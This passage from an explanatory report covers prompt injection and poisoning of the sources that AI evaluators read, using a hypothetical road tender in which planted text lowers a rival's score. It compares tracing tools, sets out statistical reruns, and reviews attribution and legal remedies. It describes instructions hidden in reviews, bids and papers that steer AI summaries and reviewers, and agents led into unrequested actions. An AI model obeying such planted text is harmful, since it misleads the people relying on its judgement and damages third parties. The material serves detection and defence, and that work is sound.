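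*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that reflect how strongly each piece of output draws on each piece of input. For each passage, it averages only the highest weights, because most of the others are noise. Several planted passages can dilute one another's weights, so the method repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages.

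Both studies planted instructions in long documents and false statements in collections of reference texts, then traced the resulting wrong answers with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for one dataset of each kind. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method flagged.

| Method | Instructions: precision | Instructions: recall | Seconds | False statements: precision and recall | Seconds |
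|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.24 | 33 |
| Shapley value, estimated | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.82 | 152 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.89 | 144 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 | 0.96 | 9 |

The recall figures for instructions understate how well the methods did. Each method named exactly five passages, but an average document had about six with planted text, judging by the figures. The highest possible recall was therefore about 0.82, and AttnTrace nearly reached it.

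Naming a fixed number of passages causes a more serious problem when there is only one planted text. TracLLM then had a recall of 0.93 but a precision of 0.24, so nearly four of the five passages it named were not planted. An investigator would still need to check each one. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, which narrows a database to a few dozen candidates, scores how responsible each one is for the wrong answer and sets a different threshold for each case, so the number of texts it names can vary.

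AttnTrace needs access to a model's internal weights, which companies do not provide for closed models, so the researchers used Llama as a stand-in when the output came from another model. In one test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed a real paper of 18,350 words that contained an instruction to praise it, and strongly recommended acceptance. Using Llama, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage with the instruction as the most influential. The result is useful, but it comes from a single paper and does not show that the instruction changed the recommendation. AI reviewers are often lenient, and GPT-4o-mini might have praised the paper without it.

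### Tools for instructions and tools for false claims

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches the input for text that would redirect a model, rather than tracing what caused the output. It first splits the input where the meaning shifts. A detector then examines the segments in growing groups to find the first point where the text contains an instruction that doesn't belong. Finally, PromptLocate looks for material after the instruction that doesn't fit the rest of the document. In one benchmark, its precision and recall were between 0.95 and 1.00. In a harder one with AI agents, recall fell to 0.73 in simulated office chats.

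Jia and colleagues also tested PromptLocate on product reviews, in a case that closely resembles sabotage. For each of 30 products, they combined seven genuine reviews with three containing an instruction to make an AI summary complain of poor quality. The instructions worked for 30% or 57% of the products, depending on the type of attack. PromptLocate missed 2% to 4% of the planted reviews and wrongly flagged at most 1% of the genuine ones. An ordinary detector that checked each review alone missed 69% to 82% and wrongly flagged 19% to 60%.

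That test is encouraging for a seller whose product page contains planted reviews. The shop could identify the accounts that posted them, although that would not prove who controls the accounts. But PromptLocate has little to detect when a review contains only a false statement. Jia and colleagues give the example of a book review with an added complaint about the plot, and doubt that any method could identify the complaint as planted.

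*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which can find planted false statements. RAGForensics starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the texts most relevant to the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer, regardless of whether the text is true. It removes the texts that do and retrieves more until it has a full set that doesn't encourage the answer.

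Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on three question-answering datasets. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the clean texts and missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones. It needs access to the whole database and works only when the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer.

Those error rates would probably be much higher for a tender. In the experiments, the reported answer was known to be false, so hardly any honest text supported it. Alder's low score, however, might be partly deserved. If a former client truthfully wrote that Alder finished four months late, RAGForensics would flag that text too, because it encourages a low score. RAGForensics can help the town find everything that counted against Alder, but the town then has to separate false claims from fair criticism.

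A newer method, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses the logs of AI agents, which can take actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. It starts with a suspicious action and works backwards. It compares each action with what the user asked for, links the actions that don't fit and follows them to the page or message that triggered them. In a test that mixed logs of successful attacks with 9,000 ordinary actions, AgentTracer found in 94% of cases where the planted instruction had entered.

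The method requires logs of the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and every action with its result. Yao and colleagues exclude attacks that lead to no action. An instruction that makes an agent remove Alder from a shortlist file might leave a suspicious action to trace, but one that only makes an evaluator write 58 instead of 81 would not.

Someone has to suspect a problem before using any of these methods. In the experiments, the researchers knew which answers were wrong and which texts they had planted. They never traced one candidate's low score to text in another candidate's document, so the methods' accuracy in a case like Alder's is unknown.

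### Comparison reruns

Finding a planted instruction in Birch's bid would justify an inquiry, but the evaluator may have ignored it. A comparison rerun repeats the same evaluation without the suspect text to see whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues use a simple version of this, removing the texts that RAGForensics has flagged and asking the original question again. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that an attack did not cause it.

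Language models often give different answers to the same request, so the town should run each version several times. Suppose it runs the evaluation 20 times with the suspect text and 20 times without it, and gets these hypothetical results.

| | Alder rejected | Alder not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| With the text | 14 | 6 |
| Without the text | 5 | 15 |

The rejection rate is 70% with the planted text and 25% without it. If those are the true rates, a single pair of runs would show a rejection with the text and none without it only 52.5% of the time (0.70 × 0.75), so nearly half of such pairs would miss a real effect.

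A single pair can also suggest an effect that doesn't exist. Alder was rejected in 19 of the 40 runs, or 47.5%. If that were the true rate with or without the text, about 25% of pairs would still show a rejection with the text and none without it.

A significance test measures how surprising the full set of results would be if the text had no effect. In that case, the 19 rejections would be spread at random over the two groups of 20. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the chance that exactly k of them fall among the runs with the text is

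C(20, k) × C(20, 19 − k) / C(40, 19)

Adding up the probabilities for 14 or more gives 0.5%. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles it to 1.0%. This calculation is called Fisher's exact test. Four rejections against one looks more lopsided, but with only five runs of each version, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 21% of the time.

The 1.0% is not the probability that the text was harmless, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect. The best estimate is that the text raised the rejection rate by 45 points, but after 40 runs, anything from about 15 to 70 points is still reasonably compatible with the results.

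The town made only one real decision, and Alder might have lost even without the planted text. If the text never helps Alder, the estimated rejection rates of 70% with the text and 25% without it imply that about 64% of the rejections with the text would not have happened without it, because (70 − 25) / 70 = 0.64. The rerun can therefore show that Alder probably lost the contract because of the text, but not that it certainly did.

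The town should decide how many runs to do before it starts. If it keeps adding runs until the result looks significant, it will eventually find an effect in harmless text. Testing many passages causes the same problem. If each of ten harmless passages has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is nearly 10%. Source tracing lowers that chance by reducing the number of passages to test.

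Removing a passage also shortens the document, which alone may affect the verdict. To check for this, the town could do a third set of runs with the passage replaced by neutral text of the same length. Theocharopoulos and colleagues planted Arabic text that changed many decisions but barely moved the average score, so any added text might have some effect.

Some systems always give the same answer to the same input. The tests of TracLLM used this setting so that others could reproduce the results. Twenty identical runs would then be no more informative than one. The town could instead vary something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the bids, and use the same variations with and without the suspect text. If the evaluator gives numerical scores, the town should compare those as well, because a fall from 81 to 58 contains more information than a rejection.

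### When the model has changed

A model update can make the test overstate or understate the planted text's effect on the original decision. Suppose the town evaluated the bids in March, and in May the supplier replaced the model with one less likely to follow planted instructions. In June, the town finds 6 rejections in 20 runs with the text and 5 in 20 without it. That suggests the text has little effect on the new model, but it may still have changed the March model's decision.

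Comparing runs from different months would be worse. If the town got 14 rejections in 20 runs with the text in March and 5 in 20 runs without it in June, the update alone might explain the difference. Both sets of runs have to use the same version, preferably alternating on the same day.

To learn about the original decision, the town needs the model version that made it. It can keep a copy of an open model, but the supplier of a closed one may withdraw it. Changes to the text-extraction software, the town's instructions or the search tool can also alter the result, as the change to Copilot did in the tests by Nestaas and colleagues. The town should therefore rerun the evaluator on the saved text of each web page instead of letting it search again.

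### Why sabotage is harder to investigate

A self-promoter usually plants text in a file that the evaluator's operator already has. If Birch's bid to a town contains an instruction to praise Birch, the town can find it by checking the bid, and the instruction indicates who benefits. The town also has a reason to check, since it might otherwise pay for the worse bid.

Text against Alder may be in any of several places, and Alder can see only some of them.

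| Where the text is | Who has a copy | Can Alder see it? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's bid | The town | Usually not | Differences between the visible page and the extracted text |
| A former client's reference | The town and the client | Only if one of them shares it | Whether the client wrote it and whether it is true |
| A public review | The website | Yes, unless someone has removed it | Instructions first, then the facts |
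| Another web page | The site's owner, and the town if it saved a copy | Yes, if Alder can find it | What it contained when the evaluator fetched it |

On its own, Alder can search for false stories about its roads and save dated copies of them. It can also ask public AI assistants about its record and note which pages they cite. But it cannot rerun the town's comparison without Birch's bid, the town's instructions and the model the town used. If Alder ran its own bid through a chatbot and got a score of 81, that would show very little about the 58 it received from a different system that also read Birch's bid.

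The people with the records may not know that anything is wrong. The town got a competent road builder, just as a shopper may get an acceptable camera when a better one was available. Alder knows that it lost, but most bidders lose, so that is weak grounds for suspicion. If the town doesn't tell Alder its score or the reasons for it, Alder may not know it has anything to complain about. By the time it does, the supplier may have replaced the model and the town may have deleted the logs.

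## Proving who planted the text and what remedies exist

Suppose the town's comparison reruns show that Alder lost the contract because of a web page falsely stating that its roads had cracked. The reruns don't show who wrote the page, because it would have lowered Alder's score just as much whoever the author was. Birch is the obvious suspect because it won the contract, but a dismissed employee, an angry resident or somebody chasing clicks could also have written the page.

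Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the point precisely:

new odds that Birch did it = old odds × (chance of the evidence if Birch did it ÷ chance of the evidence if someone else did)

If the town starts with odds of 1 to 4, it gives Birch a 20% chance of having planted the text. The rerun results are equally likely whoever wrote the page, so the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4. The wording of a text can be better evidence. Many people might invent a story about bad roads, but few apart from a bidder would write an instruction to an AI system that scores road tenders.

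### Fourteen smears and no rival

On 18 August 2026, China's Ministry of Public Security published 14 cases of people who had spread false stories about companies, mostly carmakers. Yicai's *编造智驾事故、AI生成假车祸视频 多人因编造涉企谣言被罚* (2026) reprints them all. One man invented a crash in which a car's driver-assistance system killed three people. Another claimed a car's axle had broken in a swerve test. Two others used AI to make fake crash videos.

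Stories like these would help a competing carmaker, but the police did not attribute any of them to one. They concluded that ten of the fourteen people wanted attention and followers and that the other four were venting. Thirteen received administrative penalties, and the police took criminal measures against one. None of the summaries mentions an AI evaluator.

In four cases, the false story was itself an accusation of underhand tactics. One man made up a claim that a company had organised a smear campaign against its competitors, and another made up a claim that a company paid a few hundred yuan for each smear video. Alder should therefore be careful about accusing Birch in public, because an unproven accusation could turn out to be another false statement about a rival.

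The ministry chose these cases as typical examples, and the summaries don't explain how the police ruled out a paying client, so the cases are a poor guide to how often competitors are behind smears. They do show that a false story can look like a competitor's work even when the police attribute it to an ordinary grudge or a wish for followers.

### Evidence that links a person to the text

| Evidence | What it can show | What else might explain it |
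|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Who registered or used the account that posted the text | An agency may post for many clients |
| Payments | That Birch paid the agency or website | Birch may have been buying ordinary advertising |
| Publishing orders | What text the client asked for, and where and when it was to appear | The agency may have changed the text without telling the client |
| File history | Who created and edited a document, and when | Several people may share a computer or a template |
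| Timing | Whether the text appeared soon after Birch learned of the tender | Other people may have reacted to the same news |

Suppose the false page went up two days after the town announced the tender, and investigators think this timing is three times as likely if Birch planted the page as if someone else did. The odds that Birch planted it rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. They then find an order from Birch for that article, which they think is 50 times as likely if Birch was responsible. The odds become 150:4, or 97%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given who planted the page.

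American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. In this example, the order would meet that standard, but motive and timing alone would not. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof.

Tracing an account may identify only the person who posted the text. The police could not tell whether a competitor had hired Liang and Guo just from knowing that they had posted the stories about carmakers in Shanghai. Contracts can also obscure who is responsible. In *从“谁定了标准”到“标准管不管用”* (China.com, 2026), a Chinese GEO company describes suppliers that use different companies for their brand, contracts, work and invoices, so a customer with a complaint may sue the wrong one. It proposes that suppliers disclose all their companies and how they are related.

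If the text is in Birch's own bid, the town already knows who submitted it. But an outside bid writer may have added it without Birch's knowledge, just as the Brazilian lawyers, not their client, were responsible for the text in their court filing. The town could avoid a dispute over this by making bidders responsible for everything in their bids, whoever wrote it.

Alder can rarely get account records or publishing orders by asking, but the police can demand them. An American plaintiff can normally demand documents from the defendant if the case survives the early stages, as most of Montway's claims against Nexus did. An anonymous planter is harder to pursue because Alder first has to persuade a court to order a website to identify the account holder.

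### When Alder has to prove an effect on the AI

Alder may be able to win some claims without showing that an AI read the text. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi, of Nankai University's centre for competition law, distinguish two kinds of claim under Chinese law in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* (2026).

The first category is false advertising, such as invented rankings, ratings or expert tests. If the publicity itself meets the legal definition, an authority does not also have to prove that an AI cited it or that a customer was deceived. The company has still broken the law if an AI model repeats the claim in some answers and omits it in others. What the model repeats is relevant to how far the claim spread, how much harm it did and how large the penalty should be.

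A claim of technical interference also requires proof that somebody used technical means to obstruct or damage the normal operation of another company's online service. An AI system that cites a false page may be working normally, so a false answer alone does not prove interference. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi recommend combining repeated tests over time with records of unusual citations and logs of when and where the content appeared.

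As with comparison reruns, a single answer from a model is weak evidence either way. Even if repeated tests showed that the model often repeats the false story, Alder would still need the publication records to connect the answers to a particular campaign.

A planted false claim fits the first category better, because the statement about Alder's roads is false whether or not a model reads it. A sabotage injection that tells the model to mark Alder down makes no factual claim, so Alder would probably have to argue interference, which is harder to prove, even though this kind of text has the fewest innocent explanations.

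Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi also discuss publicity in which no single statement is clearly false but the selection is misleading. For example, Birch might repeatedly publish true complaints about Alder and leave out the praise. Chen and Zhu would judge such a campaign as a whole and would not infer wrongdoing merely from how often a claim appears. This approach leaves room for honest criticism but makes the outcome harder to predict.

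### Remedies against the planter

The Lanham Act, the main American law on false advertising, covers false statements in commercial advertising about the goods, services or commercial activities of the advertiser or anyone else. A rival harmed by such a statement can sue. Alder would have to identify Birch as the source, show that the statement was advertising and connect it to a likely loss. A false story that Birch published about cracked roads could qualify. A claim based on an instruction to a model would face the same difficulty as under Chinese law.

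The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer-protection agency, has a narrower rule on reviews. The text attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) treats attacks on competitors differently in different places:

- A business may not write, create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. This applies to reviews of any business, including a rival.
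- The ban on buying such reviews covers only reviews of the buyer's own business.
- A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. This applies to reviews of any business, so it would cover a payment from Birch for a bad review of Alder.
- A business may not present a website it controls as an independent source of opinions on a market in which it competes. Birch would break this rule if it ran a supposedly neutral ranking of road builders.

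The rule also partly settles the problem of paid opinions. According to FTC staff, the ban on fake reviews concerns the reviewer's experience rather than their opinion of the product. A former client who finds Alder's work ugly could therefore write an honest review saying so, but Birch could not pay for the review on the condition that it be negative.

The rule does not cover most other planted text, such as a false news story or a reference sent privately to the town, because these are not consumer reviews. Courts can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, the figure in the December 2025 letter, but Alder cannot sue under the rule. It can only report Birch and hope that the FTC acts. The rule can apply to public-relations firms and brokers who sell fake reviews, but not to ordinary consumers or websites that merely host the reviews.

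China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers false publicity and technical interference, and it separately bans false or misleading information that damages another business's reputation. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi's examples mostly involve companies that exaggerate their own merits, so their argument about proof applies less directly to an attack on a rival. The ban on damaging a rival's reputation is the closest match for the story about Alder, though Alder might have to show some harm to its reputation.

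*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization* (Ge, 2026) divides GEO into four types, including reputation control and intervention in the model. Ge would judge them by whether they are truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate, and would also apply the law's general clause, which covers unfair conduct that no specific ban mentions. That clause might cover an instruction to mark down a rival even if a court found it to be neither false advertising nor technical interference.

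Birch may have hired an agency to plant the text. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi would hold the client mainly responsible if it ordered the fabrication or knowingly allowed it. An agency that invents claims itself, or knowingly helps a client do so, would also be liable, even if it claimed to be only a technical supplier. A publishing order would therefore be useful evidence of what Birch knew, as well as what it paid for.

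### A ruling against the AI provider

Alder does not always need to identify who planted the text. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The case involved two related publishing companies. Google's search box had suggested adding the German word for a scam to one publisher's name, and the summary for that search began by confirming the suspicion. It accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions and falsely linked them to disreputable companies.

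The summary cited a law firm's warning about a different business. Nobody had to show that a competitor had planted anything, and the publishers did not allege it. The model seems to have combined true information about one company with the name of another.

Under the applicable German law, a person who causes an unlawful interference can be ordered to stop it even if they are not at fault. Search engines usually have more protection because they only help users find what others have written. The court decided that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. The overview summarised the material in its own words and structure, added advice, and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Only Google controlled the AI and its algorithms.

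Google argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a publisher is liable for a misleading headline even if the article corrects it, and that a summary would be of little use if readers had to check every source. It added that the publishers could not sue the linked websites for statements those websites had never made, so no one would be responsible unless Google was.

The court did not need to decide whether Google might have to check a summary only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained in February and Google had not compared the summary with its sources. Alder should therefore send a dated complaint that identifies the false statement.

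The decision also helps against planted reviews. Google pointed to bad customer reviews of the publishers, but the court held that a few reviews by unknown users do not establish that an accusation is true. For statements that seriously damage a company's reputation, Google had to produce credible evidence that they were true, and it lost on those points because it did not. The publishers had to disprove a milder claim, that one of their partners was a debt-collection firm, and lost on it because they offered no evidence.

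If an AI Overview stated as fact that Alder's roads had cracked, based only on a few anonymous reviews, a court that followed this reasoning could order Google to stop. Alder would not have to show who wrote the reviews. Under the Munich order, Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, but the publishers receive no damages. Google had already replaced the summaries by the time of the judgment, but the court granted the order anyway because the same algorithms might produce the false statements again.

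UTS (2026) describes the decision as a temporary injunction that Google says it will appeal, so other courts may disagree. The decision also depends on there being a published statement. If an assistant leaves Alder out of its recommendations, or a town's evaluator lowers its score to 58 without giving a factual reason, there may be no false sentence for a court to prohibit. The court did forbid a negative opinion about the publishers because it rested on false facts, so an evaluator's written reasons could matter more to Alder than the score.

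### Platform and institutional rules

Google's spam policy defines spam as deceiving users or manipulating its search systems into "featuring content prominently", and gives manipulation of AI answers as an example. Google added that example on 15 May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), which describes the change as an extension of existing rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* explains the change in terms of companies trying to get their own site or brand into the answers.

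The definition therefore fits self-promotion best. Some of the specific bans are broader. For example, the ban on concealed text applies to any such text meant to manipulate search engines, regardless of whom it favours or harms. But a visible false article about Alder would not break that ban, and the policy has no general ban on lying about a competitor.

Anyone can report a site to Google, which may lower the site's ranking or remove it from the results. Google uses these reports to improve its spam detection and does not promise the person who complains a decision or compensation. If Birch published the story on somebody else's website, Google might penalize that site and leave Birch's ranking unchanged.

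China's standards for GEO companies are voluntary and cover contracts, pricing, manipulation and how to measure results (Pentzek, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, 2026). One took effect on 1 July 2026 and deals with services and suppliers' abilities. Another followed on 12 August and deals with the quality of information sources. China.com's *共筑AI营销合规新生态* (2026), a promotional article by a company that helped draft the July standard, describes three grades of violation, from ordinary to major, with procedures for each.

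People at the launch of that standard condemned fake data, imitation of other companies and malicious misinformation. These could cover both attacks on rivals and exaggerated self-praise. However, a trade standard is mainly useful against a company that has agreed to follow it. A customer can write the standard into a contract, but Alder has no contract with Birch's agency.

Scientific conferences have mostly responded to authors who plant text to get praise for their own papers. In 2025, ICML's organisers stated that planting a hidden instruction to get a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. Planting an instruction to reject someone else's paper is surely no better, but that description would not cover it. The European Research Council's ban on AI assessments protects applicants from both kinds of instruction if reviewers obey it, because there is then no AI verdict to change.

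| Remedy | Covers harm to a rival? | Does Alder have to identify the planter? |
|---|---|---|
| US false-advertising law | Yes, for false statements in advertising | Yes |
| FTC rule on reviews | Partly, for fake or paid-for reviews | No, but the FTC does before it can penalise anyone |
| China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law | Yes | Yes, to hold the planter liable |
| Munich ruling | Yes, if the AI publishes a false statement | No |
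| Google's spam policy | Partly, depending on the method | No, only the offending page |
| China's GEO standards | Possibly | Yes, at least the agency |
| ICML's statement on planted instructions | Only self-promotion is mentioned | The author is normally known |

Removing the original text may not end the harm. Chen Bing and Zhu Jiayi point out that copies, saved pages and later AI answers can keep a false claim circulating. They recommend testing AI systems repeatedly after a correction, without expecting the claim to disappear from every answer.

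### What a rejected applicant can demand

A rejected applicant usually wants another chance at the job, grant or contract, and may never learn who planted the text. The applicant's rights depend partly on whether the applicant is a person or a company. The Munich court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, did not apply to the publishers because they were companies. It also found that under the parts of the EU's AI Act already in force, they could only complain to a regulator.

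Under the GDPR, a job applicant in the EU can request a copy of the personal data an employer holds about them, which may include a reference or a saved web page that the employer's AI read. The employer may have to remove other people's details first. If a fully automated decision seriously affects the applicant, they can also ask for meaningful information about how the system works, have a person intervene and contest the result.

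These additional rights are weaker if a recruiter formally approved the rejection, because the employer can argue that a person made the decision. The British regulator found that many employers probably lack meaningful human involvement in such decisions, so applicants have reason to ask what the recruiter actually checked. A useful review would start from the application. A reviewer who sees the AI's low score first, or reads the same false reference without checking it, may repeat the mistake.

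Alder can rely on procurement law instead. For larger public contracts in the EU, a losing bidder can ask why its bid was rejected and what advantages the winning bid had over it. The buyer has 15 days to answer. It must also normally wait at least ten days after announcing the result before signing the contract, which gives Alder a short time to object. Alder has no right to a full copy of Birch's bid, because it may contain trade secrets.

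Alder should ask the town whether it used an AI evaluator, which outside material the evaluator read, and whether the town has kept that material and the model's version. Alder should ask the town to preserve these records right away, even if Alder has no evidence of sabotage yet. The town can then run the comparison itself without showing Alder the other bid, and have an official who hasn't seen the AI's scores judge both bids again.

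Grant applicants often depend on the funder's own appeal rules. The applicants in the British cybersecurity call won a promise of reassessment without having to prove that anyone had planted text.
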